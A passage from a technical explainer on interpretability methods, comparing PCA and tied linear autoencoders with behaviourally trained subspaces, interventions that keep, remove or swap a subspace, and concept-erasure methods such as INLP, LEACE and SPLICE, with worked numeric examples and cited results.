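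In the running example of customer reviews, x₁ represents formality (±3) and x₂ praise (±2). Let x₃ be 1 if the review asks for a refund and −1 if it doesn't, and let the network's output be 2x₃. If all eight combinations are equally common, the variances are still 9, 4 and 1.

With k = 2, the procedure returns the plane of x₁ and x₂. Consider two formal complaints, one with a refund request and one without:

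| | Activation | Output | Projected activation | Output after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With request | (3, −2, 1) | 2 | (3, −2, 0) | 0 |
| Without request | (3, −2, −1) | −2 | (3, −2, 0) | 0 |

The projection makes the two activations identical, as it does for every such pair. It has discarded the only axis that the network uses. The held-out check does not detect this loss, because the plane also retains 93% of the variance in new reviews.

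Other ways of preparing the same activations lead to x₃:

| Data | Matrix for the eigendecomposition | Direction for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews, centred | diag(9, 4, 1) | x₁ |
| Differences between matched reviews with and without a request | diag(0, 0, 4) | x₃ |
| Average activations with and without a request, centred | diag(0, 0, 1) | x₃ |
| All reviews, minus the covariance of reviews without a request | diag(0, 0, 1) | x₃ |

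Every difference between contrasting prompts in the table is (0, 0, 2), so centring the differences would leave only zeros. The researcher should either skip the centring or reverse the order within half the pairs, chosen at random.

The reviews in each pair also have to match in other respects. Suppose that adding a refund request sometimes changes the tone of the review, in either direction equally often. Each change in tone adds a difference of 6 or −6 along x₁, whose square is 36. If the tone changes in more than one pair in nine, the mean square along x₁ exceeds 4 and the first direction becomes x₁. The plain average of the differences is more robust here because the changes in tone cancel out, leaving the average at (0, 0, 2).

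Averaging activations by class limits the dimension of the extracted subspace, because the centred averages of c classes span at most c − 1 dimensions. Two classes therefore give a single direction, however wide the bottleneck is. The averages are also noisy when classes are small. In the example, the direction typically lies about 14 degrees from x₃ with 100 reviews per class and 5 degrees with 1,000.

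*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* subtracts counterfactual activations from those recorded on the task in some of its experiments. In others, it uses the cross-covariance between the activations and the output vectors of the correct answers, which requires the answers as well as the activations. In the running example, the average of the activation times the output is (0, 0, 2), which again points along x₃.

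All these methods require the researcher to guess in advance what matters. Matched pairs of formal and informal reviews would give x₁ just as cleanly, even though formality doesn't affect the output.

### Tied linear autoencoders in the literature

An arXiv search for studies that trained a tied-weight linear autoencoder on a network's activations returned eight results, none of which matched. One search can't rule out such studies, but they are apparently uncommon under that name. A likely reason is that PCA gives the same subspace without training.

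Several studies use methods similar to a tied-weight linear autoencoder. *Transformer Dynamics* compresses residual-stream activations from 4,096 dimensions to 2 with an autoencoder, but the autoencoder's intermediate layers are nonlinear. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) ties the weights, partly because the direction that detects a feature should be much the same as the one that defines it, but it adds a sparsity penalty. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021) trains a linear network with a 20-dimensional bottleneck, but the network predicts other representations from word embeddings instead of reconstructing its input.

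The closest match is in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, where Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) define a tied linear autoencoder with orthonormal columns. They use it for a mathematical analysis but train sparse autoencoders in their experiments. The evidence on real networks therefore comes from methods that learn the same kind of projection in other ways.

### Six dimensions for addition

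*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin et al., 2025) studies how a language model learns to add a fixed number k from examples. Here k is the number added, not the bottleneck width. A prompt might pair 5 with 8 and 12 with 15, so the model has to add 3 to a new number.

They first used an optimisation method to find the attention heads responsible for this ability. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, they narrowed the mechanism to three of the model's 1,024 heads. They then applied dimensionality reduction to each head separately, without training an autoencoder, and found a six-dimensional subspace within the 128 dimensions that each head outputs before the model combines the heads.

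Four of the six dimensions track the last digit of k, using trigonometric functions with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A function with period 2 can separate odd from even numbers, and functions with period 5 can separate the remainders after division by 5. Together these determine the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. The other two dimensions vary slowly with k and track its size, which separates 7 from 17 and 27.

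Six dimensions is far below the effective rank of 2,506 that Wang and colleagues measured for attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, but they used general text and all the heads in a layer. The tasks here differ only in the number to be added, and the same heads may use other dimensions on other tasks.

Hu and colleagues also derived an identity that links the subspace in which a head collects information to the one from which it extracts it. Linearity makes such a link possible. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of terms Mxⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation at an earlier token, M is a matrix belonging to the head, and the weight aⱼ is the attention paid to that token. Projecting the sum gives the code

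z = Wᵀ(Σⱼ aⱼMxⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ(MᵀW)ᵀxⱼ.

Each token contributes separately to the code, and the columns of MᵀW are the directions along which the head reads from that token. These columns are generally not orthonormal, even if those of W are. Hu and colleagues traced the contributions of individual examples and found a form of self-correction, in which later examples suppress the model's mistakes on earlier ones.

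### Dividing the whole space

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the entire activation space into orthogonal subspaces. They train a d×d orthogonal matrix R and assign each of its rows to one of several blocks. The transpose of each block, W, has orthonormal columns, so WWᵀ is the same kind of projection that a tied autoencoder learns.

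The reconstruction loss can't train R, because an activation's projections onto the subspaces add up to the activation for any choice of R. Huang and Hahn instead minimise the distance between each activation's projection and its nearest neighbour in every subspace.

In the room from the first section, suppose every activation is the sum of an arrow on the floor, which can point in one of three directions, and a vertical arrow, which can point up or down. The lengths of the arrows vary. The activations' projections onto the floor lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Their projections onto a wall are further apart because they spread over an area. Minimising the distances between neighbours therefore separates the floor from the vertical axis.

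This works best if the features in a group are mutually exclusive, like the possible identities of the previous word. A more general justification comes from entropy, which can be estimated from distances to nearest neighbours. Rotating the whole space doesn't change its total entropy, so lowering the entropy of the individual subspaces makes them less dependent on each other. The method resembles ICA, but it separates whole subspaces and keeps them perpendicular.

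The method also finds the subspaces' widths during training. For language models, it starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and merges two blocks if their mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, is too high for their size. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it found one six-dimensional subspace for each group. When 400 features in four groups were stored in 64 dimensions, it found four large subspaces and a spurious fifth with two dimensions.

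To test the method on a real network, Huang and Hahn used two mechanisms that other researchers had mapped in GPT-2 Small. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Each of five tests changed one piece of information, such as the position of a name, in one subspace at a time. A subspace that holds that information should account for most of the change in the output.

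They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest variances in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| PCA, largest variances in the largest subspaces | 0.32 |
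| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its score is the best of 24 combinations of settings, chosen on these same tests, and because the other methods had to use the subspace sizes it found. But its advantage over PCA doesn't depend on the settings. The worst combination scored 0.52, and 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56.

The text used to collect activations also mattered. With the best settings, replacing the MiniPile dataset with OpenWebText lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61, even though OpenWebText is more like GPT-2's training data. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater diversity helps.

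The method was also applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, a prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for the field of his prize. The model repeated the prompt's claim about 60% of the time. Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace with its values from prompts about an invented person raised this to 100%, as if the model could no longer use its own knowledge. Replacing the same subspace with values from prompts where only the first mention of the name was invented, which breaks the link between the question and the claim, had no effect. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, did affect the model's use of the claim. These results are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 tests because nobody has mapped the underlying mechanism in detail.

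### When the network changes

A subspace fitted to one version of a network may not suit the next. Gupte and colleagues study this for *self-consuming training*, in which each generation of a language model trains on text that the previous generation wrote. Reconstruction might get worse because the new activations are harder to compress or because the old subspace is no longer the best one, and they use the tied linear autoencoder to separate these two causes.

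Let P₀ be the original projection, Pₜ the best projection for generation t, and Cₜ the covariance matrix of the new activations. The cost of keeping the old subspace is

S = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Cₜ].

Suppose further training changes the variances in the running example from 9, 4 and 1 to 9, 2 and 3. With k = 2, the old projection keeps x₁ and x₂ and has a loss of 3. Refitting gives a projection that keeps x₁ and x₃ and has a loss of 2, so S = 1. If all three variances had instead risen by 1, the loss would have gone up from 1 to 2, but the best subspace would be the same, so S would be 0 and refitting would not help.

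The cost also depends on how far the subspace has turned. Let s be the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new subspaces, and let λ₁, ..., λ_d be the eigenvalues of Cₜ. Gupte and colleagues prove that

(λₖ − λₖ₊₁)s ≤ S ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)s.

In the example, one axis has turned by 90 degrees, so s = 1 and the bounds are 1 and 7. When λₖ and λₖ₊₁ are nearly equal, the lower bound is close to zero.

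The experiments ran Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five generations of self-training, with about 5 million tokens in each generation. A control model was trained on the same amount of human-written text. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia model's perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the text) was 2.13 times the control's, and the Gemma model's was 1.46 times the control's.

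Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models reconstructed activations less accurately with each later generation. In Gemma, reconstruction was largely unaffected at the early layer and worsened most at the late layer. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on the new activations closed most of the gap to the control in both models, which suggests that the old autoencoders were out of date and that the activations had not become much harder to compress.

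In Pythia, however, classifiers limited to one, two or five features of the fine-tuned autoencoder still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that could use all the features did about as well. Gemma showed no such lasting loss. Gupte and colleagues suggest that the freedom to rotate the code could explain the Pythia result, but the linear model doesn't establish that a rotation caused it. Each lineage also had only one training run.

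### Variance and importance

Huang and Hahn's results for GPT-2 show that a subspace with little variance can affect the model's output much more than one with high variance. In the test with years, changing one subspace that accounted for less than 4% of the variance lowered the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points. The two subspaces with the most variance together accounted for 40%, but changing either one lowered the probability by about 1 percentage point.

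Research on predicting brain activity from language models has found something similar. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) compares PCA with a regression that learns which few directions of a model's activations best predict the brain responses of people listening to language. The regression needed only tens of dimensions, with an average of 20 for one dataset, while PCA generally needed hundreds to do as well. The directions that best predict brain responses may differ from those that the language model itself uses.

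Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the difference between variance and importance precise by asking which quantities a linear regression can still predict after compression. The regression has a penalty of strength ρ on its weights, and the researcher refits it to the compressed activations. A *prior over tasks* specifies how much each possible prediction target matters. If the targets line up with the principal directions, discarding a direction with variance λ costs

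ω(λ / (λ + ρ))²,

where ω is the weight that the prior gives to that direction. The reconstruction loss, by comparison, charges λ. Here are the costs for the running example with ρ = 1:

| Axis | Reconstruction loss | Prediction, equal weights | Prediction, x₃ weighted four times as heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the losses are closer together but their order stays the same. Deshpande proves that this always holds if the only restriction on the reconstruction is its rank. A researcher with no reason to favour any task therefore does best with the same subspace as PCA.

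Unequal weights can change the subspace. With k = 2, x₃ replaces x₂ once its weight is more than 2.56 times that of x₂, and with k = 1, it replaces x₁ once its weight is more than 3.24 times that of x₁. With a weaker penalty of ρ = 0.1, these ratios fall to 1.15 and 1.18, because a lightly penalised regression can recover a low-variance direction almost as well as a high-variance one. The researcher cannot get these weights from activations alone, and has to choose them or obtain them from the network's behaviour.

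Deshpande tested unequal weights on synthetic data in tied-weight sparse autoencoders. Favouring a group of weak features reduced the error in predicting them by about a quarter compared with ordinary training, without measurably harming reconstruction.

The experiments on language models used equal weights. For GPT-2 Small, Deshpande trained three pairs of sparse autoencoders, adding the prediction term to the loss for one member of each pair. This lowered the prediction error on held-out activations by 10.6% to 11.4%, and reconstruction was as good or slightly better. Deshpande's theorem implies that a tied linear autoencoder wouldn't benefit, because equal weights don't change which directions it keeps. The gain must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as how a sparse autoencoder chooses its active features.

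Preserving what a regression can predict also doesn't guarantee that the network will work as before, since the later layers keep their old weights. When the new reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations, its output on ordinary text was slightly closer to the original than with the standard reconstructions. But its accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

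The method also did not concentrate concepts in fewer features. For one pair of autoencoders on Pythia-160M, Deshpande trained classifiers that could use only five features to detect concepts from 60 families. Classifiers using the new autoencoder's features scored 0.004 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

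## Keeping, removing and swapping a subspace

To test whether a network uses a subspace, researchers change an activation during a forward pass and run the remaining layers on the result. An orthogonal projection P allows three such interventions. Here x is an uncentred activation, μ is the mean activation over a reference dataset, and x′ is the activation for another input.

| Intervention | New activation | Question |
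|---|---|---|
| Keep | μ + P(x − μ) | Is the subspace sufficient for the behaviour? |
| Remove | x − P(x − μ) | Is the subspace necessary? |
| Swap | x + P(x′ − x) | Does the subspace carry a particular value? |

Suppose the customer reviews in the running example have mean activation (0, 0, 10), so x₃ is 11 for reviews that ask for a refund and 9 for the others. The later layers compute 2(x₃ − 10). Let x = (3, −2, 11) be the activation for a formal complaint that asks for a refund, for which the later layers output 2. Let x′ = (−3, 2, 9) be the activation for informal praise that doesn't ask for a refund.

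| Intervention | On the plane of x₁ and x₂ | Output | On the x₃ axis | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | (3, −2, 10) | 0 | (0, 0, 11) | 2 |
| Remove | (0, 0, 11) | 2 | (3, −2, 10) | 0 |
| Swap | (−3, 2, 11) | 2 | (3, −2, 9) | −2 |

The plane that a tied autoencoder learns with k = 2 fails all three tests, and the x₃ axis passes them. The swap is the most specific test because a successful swap must produce a particular new output, whereas removing a subspace can change the output simply by disrupting the computation.

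The tests can disagree, for example when a network stores a property along two directions and can use either, so that each direction is sufficient but neither is necessary. Terminology varies between papers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as sufficient for subject–verb agreement if swapping its activations between paired sentences shifts the predicted verb. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) calls keeping a subspace "mnestic" probing, as the counterpart of "amnesic" probing, which removes information.

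### Why the map has to be a projection

If a column of W has length s = 0.8 after training, WWᵀ multiplies the component along it by s² = 0.64. Removal then leaves 36% of the component, and a second removal leaves 13% of the original. A swap along x₃ moves the complaint from 11 to 9.72 instead of 9, so the output is −0.56 instead of −2. With s = 1.2, removal reverses the component's sign and leaves it at 44% of its original size.

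A partial removal also hides nothing from a linear classifier, which can multiply the remaining 36% by 2.8.

This problem arises when researchers train a tied matrix with a different loss. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains UUᵀ to make the activations of different classes indistinguishable, with a penalty that pushes UUᵀ towards a projection. The penalty can't guarantee that UUᵀ becomes one, so the method finishes by computing an exact orthogonal projection. How much of the erasure remains after this step depends on how close UUᵀ was to that projection.

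An oblique projection removes its target in a single step, but it can also change other coordinates. For example, the map P(v₁, v₂, v₃) = (v₃, 0, v₃) reads x₃ and writes its value to both x₁ and x₃. Subtracting its output from the complaint's vector gives (2, −2, 0). This removes the refund request but also lowers formality from 3 to 2. If the network also used formality, a researcher couldn't tell which change had altered the network's output.

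### Replacing a component with its mean or with zero

The removal formula replaces the component in the subspace with its mean. The simpler formula x − Px replaces it with zero. In the example, this sets x₃ to 0, which makes the output −20, although real reviews only produce outputs of 2 and −2.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero replacement removes both, while mean replacement removes only the variation. Mean replacement therefore keeps whatever is constant across the reference dataset, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. For instance, if the dataset contains only reviews, it preserves the information that the text is a review.

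The mean can be unrealistic too. In the example it is 10, which x₃ never takes. *Resample ablation* avoids this by using the value from another input, which amounts to a swap with a randomly chosen x′. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that harms the network's performance least, so the remaining harm can't be due to an unlucky choice of constant.

Replacing activations with zero is sometimes better than replacing them with their mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero did significantly less damage in convolutional image classifiers. This may be because many units in such networks output zero for most inputs.

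### Random subspaces as a control

Removing any k directions can do some damage, so researchers compare the result with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. But the two removals can take away very different amounts of the activation. A random k-dimensional subspace contains about k/d of a d-dimensional activation's squared length, which is 0.02% for one direction out of 4,096. A direction chosen for its large variance can contain thousands of times more.

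*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that, across 29 language models, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between inputs with and without the concept by 66% on average. The median ratio of this reduction to the one from removing a random direction was 2,552. That ratio roughly doubled whenever the model's width doubled, but only because removing a random direction has less effect in a wider model.

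A stricter control uses random directions with a similar variance. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) matched the variance to within 20%, and removing these directions still lowered the networks' accuracy by no more than 0.4%.

A random-subspace control needs more than one draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* found that a model restricted to as few as three random directions sometimes performed as well as the original model and sometimes far worse. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages over five random subspaces and adds a control that uses the corresponding subspace from a separately trained model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its control used a single draw and didn't match the share of the activation removed.

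### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single direction represents sentiment. They wrote short film reviews from a template, varying only an adjective and a verb, and used several methods to find a direction in the residual stream. One was PCA, whose first component is the direction a tied linear autoencoder learns with k = 1. Since the reviews differed mainly in sentiment, this component pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the average positive and negative activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

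They then swapped the component along each direction between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B. The table gives the share of predictions that flipped, at the best layer for each method:

| Direction | Template reviews | Real film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 54% |
| Difference of means | 82% | 17% |
| First principal component | 73% | 12% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

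The first principal component clearly affects the output, but it transfers poorly to real reviews. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains the direction on the effect of swapping activations along it.

Tigges and colleagues tested removal on real reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the direction found by distributed alignment search from the activations at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the learned direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Replacing the entire activation at every comma with the mean comma activation lowered it by 19, so this one direction accounts for nearly all of the commas' effect on accuracy.

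The sentiment direction doesn't always account for the full effect. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the full outputs of the relevant attention heads at the adjective and the verb flipped 97% of predictions, while swapping them only along the sentiment direction flipped 58%.

### What remains after a removal

Removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the information it carries. Jiang studied networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and removed the direction that a linear classifier used to read the answer from the activations. In one case the network's accuracy fell by nearly a third, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations was as accurate as the original classifier.

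Jiang gives the example of an activation (y, y) that stores a label y twice. If a classifier reads the first coordinate, removing that coordinate disables the classifier but leaves y in the second. After the removal, the network fails if its later layers read the first coordinate and succeeds if they read the second, so neither outcome shows whether it needs y.

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) addresses this by training a classifier, removing its direction and repeating until no linear classifier beats chance. In two pretrained models, this eliminated 71% and 89% of the accuracy, although removing a single direction had barely affected one of them. Removing random subspaces of equal dimension eliminated less than 3%. Other concepts can also remain detectable after removal. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), linear classifiers could still identify the language of a text after an estimated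 language subspace was removed.

However, removing every trace of a concept can remove too much. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if we remove exactly the direction for grammatical number, the choice of verb still reveals the number. To erase number completely, we would also have to erase the choice of verb.

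Removing a subspace can test whether a network uses that subspace, even if information about the concept remains elsewhere in the activations. But if a classifier refitted after the removal can still detect the concept, a small drop in the network's performance is inconclusive about whether the network needs the concept at all.

Guerner and colleagues propose measuring a subspace after breaking its correlation with the rest of the activation. They ask whether the subspace contains all the information about the concept and nothing else, and whether the rest of the activation keeps its other information but contains none about the concept. For the grammatical number of English verbs, a single direction came close to meeting these criteria and could control whether generated verbs were singular or plural in two language models. The same approach failed to control grammatical gender in French.

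### The least distorting way to erase a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that orthogonal projection usually isn't the least distorting way to erase a concept, even though it sends each activation to the nearest point in a given subspace. Erasing a concept determines which directions the map must send to zero, but not which subspace the edited activations lie in, and choosing that subspace well reduces the distortion.

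Belrose and colleagues aim for *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. The loss must be convex, as the usual logistic loss is. Convexity implies that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all class means are equal, the activations therefore don't help a linear classifier predict the class. They also prove the converse, so linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means.

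Let z be a label that is 1 or −1, and let c be the vector of covariances between z and the coordinates of x. The class means are equal exactly when c = 0. A linear map M changes c to Mc, so it erases the concept if Mc = 0. The orthogonal method and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) both satisfy this condition:

orthogonal: x − c·cᵀ(x − μ) / (cᵀc)

LEACE: x − c·cᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀC⁻¹c)

Like ICA, LEACE first whitens the activations, which it does by multiplying them by C^(−1/2). It then finds the component along the whitened concept direction, converts it back with C^(1/2) and subtracts it from x. The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but generally oblique in the original one. With several labels, LEACE does the same for the subspace spanned by their covariance vectors.

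For an example, let z be the sentiment of a review and let x₂ be 1 for long reviews and −1 for short ones. The other coordinate mixes the two, so x₁ = x₂ + z. If all four combinations are equally common, the covariance matrix is

C = [2 1; 1 1]

and c = (1, 0). The orthogonal method sets x₁ to zero. For LEACE, cᵀC⁻¹ = (1, −1), so the method subtracts x₁ − x₂ from x₁ and leaves (x₂, x₂).

| Review | Activation | Orthogonal | Squared change | LEACE | Squared change |
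|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, positive | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Long, negative | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Short, positive | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Short, negative | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

Both methods make positive and negative reviews identical, but the mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal method and 1 for LEACE. The orthogonal method also deletes the information about length in x₁. LEACE reconstructs it from x₂, so a later layer that reads length from x₁ still works.

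The two formulas agree exactly when c is an eigenvector of C. Orthogonal removal is therefore optimal if the concept's direction is a principal component, as it is for the refund request in the running example. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that it is also optimal after whitening.

Oblique maps can lengthen activations. In the example, LEACE maps (0, 1) to (1, 1). *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a lower bound on this stretching for maps that remove one direction and preserve another exactly. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is ρ, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5 and 3.2 for ρ = 0.95. Orthogonal removal never lengthens a vector, but it shrinks the squared length of a vector along the other direction to 1 − ρ² of its original value.

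In early experiments, Belrose and colleagues found that activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. They now mix LEACE with the orthogonal map whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The exact formula always reduces the total variance on the data used for fitting, so the growth probably came from numerical errors or from activations unlike that data.

### Experiments with LEACE

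Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier was correct fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining that classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158.

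A larger experiment erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of a language model. The researchers fitted LEACE at the first layer, ran the edited activations through to the next and fitted it again there, because each edit changes the activations that follow. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B |
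|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal removal | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information, and that orthogonal removal would have exaggerated this. But their orthogonal method had no bias term, so it replaced the component with zero instead of its mean, which may explain part of the difference between its results and LEACE's. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models also did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which is more damage than losing part-of-speech information alone should cause.

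*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated an earlier test of grammatical features in BERT. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before the grammatical relations between words were erased.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
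| Mean projection (orthogonal) | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

We can't tell from the INLP result whether the grammatical directions matter, because removing random directions did even more damage. The standard version of BERT has only 768 entries per activation, so 779 random directions cover the whole space. With mean projection and LEACE, the grammatical directions clearly mattered more than random ones. Giving the model the correct grammatical labels after either removal restored its accuracy to about 97%, which suggests the damage came mostly from the missing labels. LEACE also did less damage than mean projection for all three features tested, as we would expect from a smaller edit.

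A smaller edit doesn't always preserve the information a task needs. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose SPLICE, which erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activation and a second label. They tested it on how strongly Llama models associate professions with "he" or "she", aiming to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but keep facts, such as waitresses being women.

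In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. Orthogonal removal, LEACE and SPLICE all reduced this factor to between 0.79 and 0.85, where 1 means no effect. The corresponding factor for factual gender was 15.7 originally, 5.9 after orthogonal removal, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE strengthened the factual association instead of leaving it unchanged. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

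They prove that the choice between these methods doesn't matter if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without a weight penalty. All three maps send the same directions to zero, so an invertible linear map connects their outputs, and the classifier can compensate for it. In the example with long and short reviews, (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) are equally informative. But the choice does matter for interventions, because the network's later layers keep their old weights.

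### Limits of the guarantee

A linear decision rule can still beat chance when the class means are equal. Suppose the edited activation is 0 for all positive reviews, while for negative reviews it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. Yet if the classes are equally common, a threshold at −0.5 classifies five out of six reviews correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that rank examples. It also notes that the guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, so the class means can still differ among long reviews if an opposite difference among short reviews cancels it.

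The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they may detect differences that no linear classifier can. If an activation is 3 or −3 for positive reviews and 1 or −1 for negative ones, LEACE changes nothing, but the absolute value reveals the sentiment. *MANCE* (2026) therefore applies LEACE, then removes two directions along which the class variances differ most, and then targets the remaining nonlinear information. According to *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), erasing such differences by applying a different map to each class can add information about the label, because the edit itself depends on the class.

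LEACE can also erase too much, because it removes every direction that covaries with the labels, however weakly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concept has as many independent components as the activation, and LEACE maps every activation to zero.

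## Learning a subspace from the network's behaviour

A tied linear autoencoder trained on reconstruction keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. To find directions that affect the output, researchers insert the projection into the forward pass, run the later layers on the result, and train W on a behavioural loss that measures how far the new output is from a target. The gradient passes through the later layers to W, but the network's own weights stay frozen, because otherwise the network could adapt to the projection and would no longer be the one under study.

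### The running example

In the example of customer reviews, the centred activations hold formality (x₁ = ±3), praise (x₂ = ±2) and refund requests (x₃ = ±1), and the later layers output 2x₃. Suppose we keep a single direction w of length 1, so that the later layers receive wwᵀx, and train w to preserve the original output. The mean squared change in the output is

L(w) = 4[1 − 2w₃² + w₃²(9w₁² + 4w₂² + w₃²)].

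| Direction kept | Reconstruction loss | Behavioural loss |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 4 |
| x₂ | 10 | 4 |
| x₃ | 13 | 0 |

With k = 1, the behavioural loss selects the axis with variance 1, which is the worst of the three for reconstruction.

Training doesn't always reach this minimum. If w starts along x₁ and turns towards x₃, the loss rises from 4 to about 10 at an angle of 41 degrees before it falls to 0. A slightly tilted w reads mostly formality and writes some of it into x₃. This disturbs the output more than the small amount of refund information helps, so gradient descent that starts from the first principal component stays there. Random restarts help, as do better training pairs. If we train w by swapping its component between reviews that differ only in the refund request, the loss is 16(1 − w₃²)², which falls steadily as w turns from x₁ to x₃.

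### Why the weights have to be tied and orthonormal

With a reconstruction loss, an untied encoder E and decoder D learn the same projection as tied weights. A behavioural loss does not guarantee this, because D can write to a different direction from the one E reads. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network uses praise, and trains E and D so that swapping in the code of a complaint lowers the output. The test should fail because the network ignores praise, but E can read x₂ and D can write the result to x₃. Swapping the code of a complaint (x₂ = −2) into a review with praise (x₂ = 2) then lowers x₃ by 4, and if both reviewers ask for a refund, the output drops from 2 to −6. E and D have added a link between praise and the output that the network itself does not have.

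Tied weights with orthonormal columns limit this leakage. For w = (0, a, b), a difference along x₂ changes x₃ by ab times that difference. If w has length 1, ab is at most ½; otherwise it can be arbitrarily large. The same limit holds for every orthogonal projection, whose off-diagonal entries cannot exceed ½ in size. Researchers therefore impose orthonormality, for example with a QR factorisation. But up to half of a difference can still leak from one axis to another. With w = (0, 1, 1)/√2, the same swap lowers x₃ by 2 and the output from 2 to −2.

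LoReFT, a method for fine-tuning language models, separates reading from writing on purpose. It replaces an activation with

x + W(Ax + b − Wᵀx),

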